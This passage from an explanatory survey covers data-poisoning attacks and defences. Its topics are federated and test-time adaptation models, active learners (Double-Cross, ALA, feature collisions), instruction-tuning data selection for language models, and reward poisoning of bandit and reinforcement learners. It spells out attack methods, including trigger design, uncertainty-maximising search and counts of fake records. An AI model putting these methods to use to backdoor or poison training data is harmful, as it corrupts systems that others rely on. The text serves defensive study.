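Their most dramatic result comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker could change the updates directly. After 20,000 clean training steps and 1,000 malicious ones, a CIFAR-10 image classifier was still 82.09% accurate. One more step, on a clean batch, cut its accuracy to 27.66%. The attack was not small, since the malicious steps made up about 4.8% of training up to that point. The table shows accuracy after the last step when the learner also limited the length of each gradient.

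| Limit on gradient length | One poisoned batch, no preparation | 1,000 malicious steps, then a clean batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.39% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.68% | 80.98% |

A tight limit prevented most of the damage in these runs, but it also slowed ordinary learning.

In the online setting, the attacker could alter only the images, and the effect was much weaker. The final batch lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, from 81.2% to 70.1%. A slightly larger drop required changing the learner's momentum setting, which someone who only supplies data can't normally do. When the attacker altered 10% of each batch, the largest drop was about 6 points. Without a preparation phase, a poisoned batch lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

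### Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

Some models keep learning after deployment without labels. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts to the inputs it is classifying, for example when fog changes a camera's images. Many methods recalculate the average and spread of each internal feature over the current batch, then change some parameters to make the model's predictions more confident.

If a service batches several users' inputs together, one user can affect the others' results. Suppose a feature averages 0 over 90 honest images, and an attacker adds 10 images in which it equals 5. The batch average becomes 0.5, so the model subtracts 0.5 from that feature in every honest image. The attack uses no false labels, and the operator can't measure accuracy without correct ones. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which a few poisoned test inputs substantially reduced the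 benefit of adaptation.

In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) made the model misclassify only images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch. The attacker knows the original model, but not the adaptation method or the other users' inputs. The attacker prepares images by simulating batches on a local copy of the model, and changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. These images must be in the same batch as the victim's.

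Across three image datasets, two triggers and five adaptation methods, average attack success rates ranged from about 67% to 97%. Without the attack, the model gave the attacker's answer for less than 4% of these images. The mix of classes predicted for other images stayed nearly the same as usual, so an operator watching for a sudden excess of one class could miss the attack.

Existing defences were only partly effective. Two of the adaptation methods discard uncertain inputs, but the malicious images made the model more confident than images from honest users did. Replacing the batch average with a median left the attack's success rate at about 80%. Averaging the model's weights over time cut it to about 13%, but it rose to about 41% when Nguyen and Nguyen also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images. Adapting a separate copy of the model for each user would stop users from affecting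 each other, but each copy would have fewer inputs to learn from.

### Which filters stop an attack

For learners that do receive labels, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) shows when common filters stop an attacker from reaching a chosen model. It studies logistic regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, where a sample with input x and label y always pushes the weights in the direction of y × x. To reach the target, the attacker needs a combination of pushes that the filter permits. If every permitted push points away from the target, no number of poisoned samples is enough.

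Suppose a model has one weight and a learning rate of 0.05, and the positive and negative classes are centred at 2 and −2. Training on honest data raises the weight, and the attacker wants to lower it by 2.

- A filter that accepts every input between −3 and 3 lets the attacker send −3 with a positive label. Each such item lowers the weight by at most 0.15, so the attack needs at least 14 samples.
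- A filter that rejects anything more than 2.5 from the centre of its class accepts positive items only down to −0.5. Each one lowers the weight by at most 0.025, so the attack needs at least 80.
- If the permitted distance is 1, all positive items lie between 1 and 3 and all negative ones between −3 and −1. Every item raises the weight, so the attack is impossible.

An honest annotator who labels inputs by their sign would also make it impossible, because they would give the input −3 a negative label, which would raise the weight.

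The table gives the general conditions. The slab filter measures an item's distance from its class centre only along the line joining the two class centres.

| Filter | When a simple attack can reach the target quickly | When no attack can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on input length | Always, though a tight limit slows it | Never |
| Distance from class centre | The limit is larger than the distance from zero to either centre | Both centres push away from the target, and the limit is too tight to allow any item that doesn't |
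| Slab | The permitted band for either class includes zero | Neither band includes zero, and the attacker has to push against the direction that separates the classes |
| Labels from an annotator | Correctly labelled inputs of any small size can push straight towards the target | All correctly labelled inputs fall in a convex region that contains no push towards the target |

Between these extremes, the result depends on the data. With a length limit R, getting ten times closer to the target takes only a fixed number of extra samples. When R is small, the number of samples is roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × R), as in the minimum derived earlier.

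Wang and colleagues tested the first three filters on medical records, digits, clothing pictures and film reviews. The attacker tried to reverse the classifier by adding 80 to 200 samples at the end of the stream. The slab filter was strongest, and in theory could make the attack impossible while accepting 70% to 80% of clean items. It can be strict in the direction that matters most while letting clean items vary in others.

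The distance and slab filters need clean examples to calculate the class centres. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker can't corrupt these examples. If a service recalculates the centres from the live stream, an attacker might be able to shift them gradually and widen what the filter accepts.

### Why an easy task is safer

A filter also rejects clean samples, which slows the model's recovery from poison. How much this matters depends on how quickly the model learns the task. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial tasks. In both, the attacker adds one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones, and the only filter is a limit on input length.

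In the easy task, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Each clean item contains everything the model has to learn, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean items.

The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean item contains information about only one of them. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean items. A poisoned sample can push all 10,000 weights slightly in the wrong direction, while a clean item corrects only one. At the learning rate of 1 used here, a poisoned sample that spreads its effect evenly moves each weight by up to 0.01. Each weight is corrected about once every 10,000 clean items, and the attacker sends 1,000 samples in that time.

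Real data followed the same pattern. The attacker poisoned 10% of each stream, which was 40 of 400 medical records and 100 of 1,000 items in each of the other streams. The film reviews had the most errors and the medical records the fewest. On the reviews, weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned samples. The slab filter worked best on all four datasets. Filters generally did best when they kept 70% or 90% of the items, because stricter ones removed too much honest data and looser ones let the poison work quickly.

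### Slower updates, checks and rollback

A lower learning rate slows attackers, but it also slows learning from honest data. Suppose spammers change their methods and the filter's weights need to move by 2. With a learning rate of 0.025 and an R of 1, the filter needs at least 80 honest examples to catch up. Wang and Chaudhuri found that reducing the rate over time protects late updates but leaves early ones exposed. They recommend, but did not test, averaging the weights over the recent half of the stream so that no model depends heavily on a few items. The later results on test-time adaptation suggest that averaging helps but that attackers can partly get around it.

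Operators can also delay updates, for example by holding new items for a day before training on them. This gives them time to find groups of related accounts or bursts of similar reports. It should also make it harder for an attacker to react to the model, because each poisoned sample takes effect later. However, a spam filter would then be at least a day behind every new type of spam.

A held-out check tests the model on trusted examples that the attacker can't change. An operator can use the step-count formula to decide how often to run it. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an R of 1, 20 items can move the weights by at most 1, so an operator who considers a shift of 1 safe could run a check after every 20 items. But the distance moved is not always a good measure of damage, since the model in the delayed attack collapsed after one step.

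A defender can counter that attack by applying each update to a copy of the model and releasing the copy only if it passes the accuracy check on trusted examples. This would catch a fall from 82% to 28% before it affected any user. It requires extra computing, and the trusted examples have to be updated as the real data changes, or the check will reject useful updates. Like other accuracy checks, it would miss most backdoors.

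If a bad update gets through, the operator can roll back to an earlier saved model. After a delayed attack, the latest saved model may look accurate even though the attack has already prepared it to collapse, so the operator has to return to a version from before the preparation phase. In Pang and colleagues' simulation, that means going back at least 1,000 steps. The model also loses everything it learned from honest data in that time, unless the operator has kept the data and can retrain on the items that seem safe.

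## Can an attacker make an active learner pick the poisoned samples?

An attacker can make an active learner pick poisoned samples if they can find out what makes the model unsure. An active learner sends the items it is unsure about to human annotators, so an attacker who designs poisoned samples to look uncertain can get most of them labelled and added to the training data. The attack can work even if the annotators label every item correctly. Filtering out unusual items as a defence conflicts with the purpose of active learning, which is to find items unlike those the model already knows.

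### How the learner measures uncertainty

For each unlabelled item, a classifier gives every class a probability. Two common acquisition functions turn these probabilities into a score:

entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

margin = highest probability − second-highest probability

An uncertain prediction has a high entropy and a small margin. The table compares two predictions for a classifier with three classes.

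| Probabilities | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.05 |

Entropy for three classes can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, so the second prediction is close to a pure guess. Both rules would send that item to an annotator first, and so would a third rule, least confidence, which picks the items whose most likely class has the lowest probability.

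Some systems rank the whole pool and label the top-ranked items. Others label every arriving item whose score passes a fixed threshold. These are easier to attack because the poisoned samples don't have to outrank clean ones.

Getting poisoned samples selected is a real obstacle for attackers. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) compared poisoning images before selection with poisoning images that the learner had already selected. Poisoning after selection consistently gave a higher attack success rate. Few outsiders could poison images at that stage, although someone at a labelling company might. Other attackers have to design samples that the learner will pick.

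### Double-Cross: a trigger that annotators overlook

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) describes an attacker who wants to get racist adverts past a classifier. The attacker first uploads harmless adverts that carry a faint pattern. If the classifier has low confidence in its predictions for them, annotators review them and correctly label them as acceptable. After retraining, the classifier associates the pattern with that label, and the attacker can add the pattern to adverts that would otherwise be blocked. This is a clean-label backdoor, so a few samples can be enough.

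The attacker cannot read the model's parameters but can send it images and see its answers. The attacker designs the trigger by training a generator, a second neural network that produces faint noise patterns. The training penalises patterns that are too strong, because annotators might notice them, or too weak, because the model might not learn them. It also penalises patterns that leave the victim model with a large margin. If the model returns labels without probabilities, the attacker instead penalises patterns that leave the image correctly classified, since a model is more likely to be unsure about an image it gets wrong.

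The attacker then adds the same trigger to many images of the target class and submits them. The attacker can later activate the backdoor with a brighter trigger, which raises the success rate without changing what the annotators saw.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report that retrained models gave the attacker's label to over 90% of triggered images, with no loss of accuracy on normal ones. On ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the poisoned samples made up less than 0.1% of the training data. One example used 778 poisoned samples, which is still a large share of the target class, since an average ImageNet class has only about 1,280 images.

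The attack was weaker on smaller images, where noise is harder to hide. When the attacker saw only labels, the average success rate was 67.67% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 48.14% on SVHN, a set of house-number images. The CIFAR-10 attack used about 28 poisoned samples in each of 50 rounds of retraining, about 1,400 in total. Repeating the attack also helped on ImageNet, where 256 poisoned samples in each of two rounds worked better than 512 in a single round.

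To test the attack on real annotators, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues set up their own model on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial platform that sends uncertain items to crowd workers for labeling. By default, SageMaker sent them any image with a margin below 0.5. This included all the triggered images, because the attack had been tuned against a stricter threshold of 0.3.

The workers labelled 1,000 images, of which 210 carried a trigger. They gave 98.1% of the triggered images the label the attacker wanted and marked the other four as "unsure". They labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly. The task was easy, since the workers chose between five very different classes, such as crayfish and owls. The trial confirmed that the images would pass selection and labelling, but it did not test the final step of the attack, because nobody retrained the model on the workers' labels.

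### ALA: searching for the most uncertain version of an image

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, assume a stronger attacker, who can read the model's architecture and parameters before each selection. The attacker can alter some of the new images before they enter the pool, but not their labels. The attack, called ALA, works as follows:

1. The attacker ranks the new images by entropy and goes down the list until there are enough images of the target class.
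2. For each one, a program makes 100 variants by adding noise, blurring the image or changing its brightness and contrast.
3. The program adds the trigger to every variant, keeps the one with the highest entropy, removes its trigger and uses it to make the next 100 variants.
4. After up to 15 rounds, the attacker submits the most uncertain triggered version.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, Zhi and colleagues built the pool from the dataset's 10,000 test images, and the attacker poisoned 0.5% of it, or about 50 images. The learner chose 100 images at a time until it had labels for 1,000. The table shows the results for a trigger made of faint waves, averaged over all ten target classes.

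| Acquisition function | Poison selected, without search | Poison selected, with search | Attack success, without search | Attack success, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Random selection | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |

Under entropy, the search got about 45 of the 50 poisoned samples selected, compared with about 4 under random selection. Poisoned samples made up 0.5% of the pool but about 4.5% of the newly labelled data. Nearly all of them were selected in the first batch, so about 45 of its 100 images were poisoned and belonged to a single class. An operator who checked the mix of classes in that batch might well have noticed.

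Even when Zhi and colleagues forced the learner to take every poisoned sample in the first batch, attack success was only 46%. They treat this as an estimate of the most that better selection could achieve, although the attack on least-confidence selection slightly exceeded it. A success rate of about 10% means that the backdoor has no effect, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class anyway.

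The search helped less against margin selection, probably because it maximised entropy, which can rank samples differently from margin. A prediction of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.74, compared with 1.08 for the uncertain prediction in the earlier example, but margin selection would pick it first because its margin is only 0.01.

The paper's headline success rate of 94% comes from SVHN with 1% of the pool poisoned. Random selection gave 84.4% in that test, so manipulating the acquisition function added only about ten percentage points. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 48.1% under entropy-based selection and 19.9% under random selection. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the figures were 34.2% and 21.6%. A different clean-label trigger did not work at all on SVHN.

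The advantage disappeared when the attacker lacked the model's parameters. Zhi and colleagues prepared poisoned samples on a substitute model that had either a different architecture or the same architecture with a different random starting point. Both the share of poisoned samples selected and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection. This may be because two models with similar accuracy can be unsure about different images.

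This is consistent with the Double-Cross results. That attacker also lacked the parameters, but measured uncertainty on the victim model itself by sending it up to about 520,000 images. Limiting queries would make this harder. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stopped training the generator early to save queries, the victim model could still learn the trigger, but the trigger was often easier to see.

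### Feature collisions: making different images look the same to the model

Developers with little labelled data often combine active learning with transfer learning. They freeze a large pretrained network and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Then they train only a small classifier, called the head, on those numbers. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) shows that this gives outsiders another way to attack the model, because many developers use the same public extractors.

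The attacker takes images from every class and alters each one slightly so that the extractor gives them all the same features. For an image x and an extractor f, the attacker looks for a change δ that minimises:

distance between f(x + δ) and μ + β × size of δ

Here μ is the shared target, a list of zeros in the experiments, and β sets how strongly the attacker favours small changes. To an annotator, the poisoned images still look like a dog, a horse and a bird, and their correct labels differ. The head receives identical numbers for all three, so it cannot learn to tell them apart. The conflicting labels keep the head's uncertainty high, so the learner keeps requesting more poisoned samples.

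Müller and Böttinger started each learner with 20 clean labelled items and let it request 500 more from a pool that contained 500 poisoned samples. With a one-layer head, all 500 requests went to poisoned samples on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, poisoned samples made up about 1.3% of the pool but 96% of the final labelled data. On STL-10, another set of photographs, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 34.7%. With a two-layer head, accuracy on STL-10 fell less, from 84.4% to 70.0%, even though 86% of the requests still went to poisoned samples.

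This untargeted attack needed poisoned samples to make up an overwhelming share of the labelled data, as attacks that cause general damage usually do. So few samples were enough because the learner picked almost none of the clean data for labelling.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker submits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Cross | Many answers from the victim model, with or without probabilities | Images of one class with a faint shared trigger | Backdoor |
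| ALA | The victim model's architecture and parameters | Images of one class, altered to raise entropy, with a trigger | Backdoor |
| Feature collision | The public feature extractor, but not the head or the acquisition function | Images of all classes, altered to share the same features | General loss of accuracy |

The feature-collision attacker needs the least access to the victim, but the attack depends on the extractor staying frozen. Retraining the extractor together with the head eliminated the effect. But retraining requires much more computing and many labelled examples, which a developer doesn't have at the start of active learning. With a small dataset, the retrained extractor may also overfit, memorising the examples instead of learning general patterns.

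### The same weakness in language model training

Developers of language models often use a program to score examples and choose which ones to train on. An attacker can exploit the scoring rule in the same way, even though no annotator is involved. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a data supplier who writes many versions of each harmful example, scores them with a copy of the selection program and submits the version with the highest score.

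They measure how much selection concentrates the poison:

enrichment = poisoning rate among selected items ÷ poisoning rate in the pool

Enrichment equals the share of poison selected divided by the share of all items selected. For ALA under entropy, that is 89.4% divided by 10%, or about 9. A learner that labels only 1% of its pool could in principle concentrate poison a hundredfold, so an attacker can gain more from a more selective learner. Ren and colleagues measured an enrichment of 10.78 when 1% of the pool was poisoned.

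Quality scores may be similar across models, unlike the uncertainty scores that ALA exploits. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports that samples optimised to survive quality-based selection also worked on other models, and that other selection methods tended to keep them.

### Changing how the learner selects

The simplest defence is to choose some items at random. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested this mixed selection against a version of a 2014 attack that adds samples near the boundary between two classes, where a classifier is least certain. The original attack relied on annotators mislabelling these samples. Miller and colleagues showed that the attack also worked with honest labels, but that mixed selection defeated it without a significant loss of accuracy or learning speed.

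Those experiments used a simple classifier with two classes, and the result may not carry over to ALA. If the learner chose half of ALA's first batch at random, it would still fill the other 50 places with the highest-entropy images, most of which could be poisoned. Random selection might help, because poisoned samples left out of the first batch were seldom selected later. However, Zhi and colleagues suggest randomisation only as a possible defence.

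Choosing everything at random would remove the attacker's advantage, but it would also give up the reduction in labeling that justifies active learning. Random selection also doesn't stop a strong trigger, which still had an 84.4% success rate on SVHN. Mixing selection criteria has other benefits. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) points out that operators may also want labels for the strangest items, which could belong to an unknown class, or for items that probably belong to a class of special interest.

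Another option is to select only items that score well under several acquisition functions. Ren and colleagues tested this on language model data. One selection program concentrated examples of insecure code 6.67-fold, while another rejected all of them. Requiring a high rank from two dissimilar programs removed all of this poison, and the trained model's insecure answers fell from 56 out of 90 to none. For false facts, the concentration fell from 3.59-fold to 0.67-fold. The defence needs a second round of scoring, and it discards clean items that only one program ranks highly. It also depends on the programs ranking the poison differently, so samples that survive many selection methods would weaken it.

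Theory also suggests that making an active learner safe against poisoning requires more labels. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* studies active learners that guarantee some of their predictions even if an attacker has corrupted part of the pool. The analysis indicates that learners offering the strongest kind of guarantee need substantially fewer labels than ordinary training only when the corrupted share is small.

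### Checking the selected items

Operators can also screen items after selection, which takes less work than checking the whole pool. In the ALA experiment, they would check 1,000 images instead of 10,000.

An anomaly filter, which removes items unlike the existing data, is poorly suited to active learning. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different from the old ones. The model is unsure about these images and needs labels for them, but the filter would discard them as anomalies. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out this conflict but don't solve it. A narrower check might do less harm. For example, it could look for feature collisions, which should appear as a large group of items with almost identical features but different labels. Such groups are rare in clean data.

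Ren and colleagues check suppliers instead of individual items. Suppose a supplier provides 50 of 10,000 items and the learner selects 1,000. A random selection would include about 5 of the supplier's items. If the learner selects 45 of them, the supplier is worth investigating. The test needs no labels and no knowledge of the attack, but it can also flag an honest supplier whose data are unusually useful. An attacker could avoid it by spreading the items over 50 accounts, if accounts are easy to obtain.

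Double labelling, in which two or more people label each item, protects against careless or dishonest annotators. With a budget of 1,000 labels, it also at least halves the number of items the learner can use. It does nothing against a clean-label attack, because the poisoned samples are already correctly labelled. In the SageMaker trial, three workers labelled each image, but the correct label for a picture of a rottweiler with a trigger is still "rottweiler". The damage comes from the trigger repeatedly appearing with that correct label. Annotators could reject images that look odd, as Miller and colleagues suggest, but the SageMaker workers were unsure about only 4 of the 210 triggered images.

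Developers can also train the model to ignore small changes to its input. On CIFAR-10, this reduced Double-Cross's success rate from over 60% to between 15.5% and 23.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 95% to about 90%.

### Using active learning to find bad data

Active learning can also help defend against wrong labels. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) combined it with training on artificially altered examples. Under a mislabelling attack, this method reached 89% accuracy using a third of the data on average, while random selection reached about 50%. The test used only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs, so 50% is no better than guessing.

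*DLP* (2024) uses an active learner's selection rules to separate clean from poisoned samples in a dataset that already has labels. It treats all the labels as unknown and then decides which to trust. It assumes that poisoned samples are the easiest to predict, because a trigger is a simple clue to the label, and that the hardest samples are clean. But ALA deliberately makes its poisoned samples hard to predict, at least until the model has learned the trigger, so a defender who trusted the hardest samples before then would be trusting poisoned ones.

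## How cheaply can false rewards mislead a learner?

By changing a few rewards, an attacker can make a standard learner choose a bad option almost every time, because the learner soon stops trying the options that the attacker makes look worse. An attacker who can only submit valid clicks or ratings through fake users may need thousands of false records. Robust algorithms can keep the loss roughly proportional to the tampering, but this helps only if the tampering is small compared with the length of the run.

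### Learning from clicks

Suppose a news site wants to show readers the article they like most. It doesn't know which one that is, so it has to show articles and see how readers respond. This is a bandit problem, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, and the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

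An ε-greedy learner usually picks the option with the highest average payoff so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Developers often reduce ε over time. A UCB learner (short for "upper confidence bound") doesn't choose at random. In round t, it picks the option with the highest value of:

average payoff + 3σ × √(ln t / N)

N is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and σ describes how much payoffs vary. The second term is a bonus for options with few tries, so the learner eventually returns to each of them.

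### Making the other options look bad

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each of the learner's choices and its payoff, and can change the payoff before the learner receives it. Whenever the learner picks an option other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers the payoff enough to keep that option's average payoff below the target's. The attacker never changes the target's own payoffs.

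In a simple example, a site has two articles, A and B. The payoff is the share of the article that a reader finishes, which is always 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The attacker wants the site to show B, so they subtract 0.3 from the payoff whenever the site shows A. The learner tries each article once. After that, in round t, it explores with probability 1/t, choosing either article with equal chance.

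| Rounds | Average number of times the learner tries A | Total tampering if the attacker lowers A | Total tampering if the attacker raises B by 0.3 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 1.5 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 2.2 | about 300,000 |

The learner now rates A as the worse article and shows it only when exploring. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T grows like ln T, so multiplying the number of rounds by 100 adds only about 2.3 tries of A. Raising B's rewards instead requires far more tampering, because a successful attack makes the learner show B in nearly every round, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time.

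UCB also returns to bad options less and less often. If the attacker keeps an option's average at least m below the target's, UCB tries that option again only when its bonus exceeds m, which requires N to be below 9σ² ln T / m². Jun and colleagues prove that the total number of tries for each such option is at most 2 more than that limit. If σ is 0.1 and m is 0.3, the maximum is about 18 tries in ten million rounds.

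Real payoffs vary, and the attacker doesn't know the true averages. Jun and colleagues therefore have the attacker estimate them from the payoffs seen so far and add a safety margin. They prove that the total tampering still grows only with log T. In one simulation, an ε-greedy learner chose the worse of two options in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 rounds without the attack. In another, UCB chose the worse option in all but 2 of ten million rounds. The attacker changes a payoff only when the learner chooses the better option, so it needed at most six false rewards in the first simulation and two in the second.

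*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the rewards in total to mislead UCB, and the paper's own attack comes close to that bound. The paper suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at random.

Many recommenders also use information about each reader, called the context, which gives attackers more to change. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists attacks on such systems that alter the reward, the context or the learner's chosen action.

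### Fake users and valid ratings

Jun and colleagues' attacker changes real readers' feedback, which few outsiders could do, and can lower a payoff by any amount. A fake user can rate any item, including ones the system did not recommend, but can't give a rating of minus 50 when the minimum is one star. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, study an attacker who can only add false records within the valid range. They count the false records and measure how far the ratings are from the truth.

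Suppose a rival restaurant has 100 ratings averaging 4.5 stars, and the attacker wants to lower that average to 3, safely below the target's. This takes 75 one-star ratings, because (450 + 75) / 175 = 3. Zeng and colleagues prove that UCB will then probably avoid the rival for a period that grows exponentially with the number of ratings on file. They also describe an attack that adds small batches over time, for attackers who can't create many fake users at once. In both attacks, the ratio of false records to rounds approaches zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

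The attack works only if the target's average is clearly above the lowest possible rating, because otherwise the attacker can't push the rivals' averages below the target's. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. It covers systems that start with a log of past interactions, to which the attacker can add false records only before launch.

The required number of false records can be large even though it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. Suppose UCB chooses among ten articles for a million rounds, each payoff is a click (1) or no click (0), σ is 0.5 and the log holds little genuine data. If the target's click rate is 30%, false non-clicks can bring each rival's average close to 0, but there must be enough of them to keep the rival's exploration bonus below 0.3. This takes 9σ² ln T / 0.3², or about 345 records per rival and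 about 3,100 across all nine rivals.

If almost nobody clicks on the target, the attacker also has to add false clicks for it. A million rounds of genuine feedback will dilute them, so raising the target's average by x for the whole run takes about x × T false clicks. The total for K options is then roughly:

x × T + (K − 1) × 9σ² ln T / x²

An x of about 0.08 requires the fewest false records here, some 124,000, with two-thirds of them for the target. In this situation the number grows roughly with T^(2/3). Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack that makes UCB choose the target every time can use substantially fewer. The attack fits research the paper cites on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews.

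### When actions have consequences

In most reinforcement learning, an action also changes the agent's situation, called its state. A delivery robot that turns left faces different choices from one that turns right. In this setting, the attacker wants the agent to learn a whole target policy, which may differ from the best policy in only a few states.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attack an agent that learns from a stored dataset. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker knows the dataset and the learning method, and can change only the rewards. Ma and colleagues prove that if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the data cover every combination, the attacker can always make the agent learn any chosen policy. If cost is the sum of all changes to the rewards, the cheapest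 attack costs:

- at least ½ × (1 − γ) × D × (number of records of the rarest state and action)
- at most ½ × (1 + γ) × D × (total number of records)

D measures how much worse the target policy's actions are than the best alternatives, plus a safety margin. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count for the agent.

Both limits grow tenfold when there are ten times as many records of every kind. The growth isn't logarithmic here because this agent can't stop collecting data on an option that looks bad. It averages whatever the dataset contains, so the attacker has to outweigh all the honest records, as in attacks that cause general damage.

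A small total change to the rewards doesn't necessarily mean few poisoned samples. In one test, Ma and colleagues sent a simulated vehicle to the wrong destination by making very small changes to individual rewards in a dataset of 400 records. They measured the total change as the square root of the sum of squared changes, which was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. They note that minimising the plain sum of changes instead produces attacks that alter only a small share of the records.

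*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can alter either the rewards or the transitions (the probabilities of moving from one state to another). For example, someone who manipulates demand for a product changes the transitions for an agent that manages stock. If the agent plans from a complete description of the environment, the attack is measured by how much it changes that description. The attacker can always succeed by changing rewards, but not always by changing transitions. If every state and action gives the same reward, no change to the transitions makes one policy better than another. A follow-up, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2020), lets the attacker manipulate both.

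If the agent learns while acting, the attacker again needs to alter only a few steps. The attacker changes the feedback only when the agent departs from the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the expected number of altered steps is at most proportional to the agent's regret in the altered environment, plus a constant. Misleading an agent that learns quickly therefore takes fewer altered steps. If the agent's regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, a run 100 times as long needs at most about ten times as many altered steps. The attacker doesn't have to know which learning algorithm the agent uses.

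### Limits on each change, and attackers that adapt

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) limits how much the attacker can change any one reward but lets the attacker change every reward. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values, each estimating the total future reward from taking an action in a state. The attacker tries to minimize the number of rounds in which the agent has not yet adopted the target policy.

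If the limit on each change is L, the attacker can shift a Q-value by at most L / (1 − γ) in the long run. Lowering the best action and raising another can therefore close a gap of up to 2L / (1 − γ) between them. If the smallest gap in any state is G, the agent eventually learns the right policy whenever:

L < (1 − γ) × G / 2

With a γ of 0.9 and a gap of 1, the agent is safe if each change to the reward is below 0.05, even if the attack never stops. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is clearly better than the others. Their guarantee assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and suitably reduces its learning rate.

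Above a higher threshold, the attacker can force the target policy. A non-adaptive attacker changes rewards according to a fixed rule, while an adaptive attacker also tracks the agent's Q-values and guides the agent towards the states that matter. The time a non-adaptive attack needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. The time an adaptive attack needs grows much more slowly if the attacker can make large changes and targets only a few states.

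Zhang and colleagues tested this on a row of five states with a goal at one end. An adaptive attack with a limit of 1 took about 30 rounds, while a non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 took about 9,430. This comparison is unfair because the limits differ, and at a limit of 0.1 adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones. But when both had a limit of 2, the number of rounds grew exponentially with the length of the row for the non-adaptive attack and only linearly for the adaptive one.

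### Algorithms that limit the loss

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, designed bandit algorithms for cases where total tampering is at most C. Standard algorithms fail in such cases because a little tampering can make them discard the best option, as Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) explain in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. In the first guarantee, C multiplied a term that depends on the number of rounds. Gupta and colleagues improved this to a sum:

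regret ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + constant × C

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) calls this additive form the standard benchmark.

A simple learner shows where the C comes from. Suppose C is known to be at most 30 and the two articles' payoffs differ by 0.2. The learner tries each article 300 times before choosing one for good. Tampering of 30 can change the difference between the two averages by at most 30/300 = 0.1, so the better article still has the higher average. Trying the worse article 300 times loses 300 × 0.2 = 60, which is 2 × C. If C doubles, the learner needs twice as many tries and loses twice as much. The algorithm by Gupta and colleagues works without C being known in advance.

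Researchers have since extended this work to other recommenders, including ones that show a ranked list, as in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025).

### Why the attacks and the guarantees are both correct

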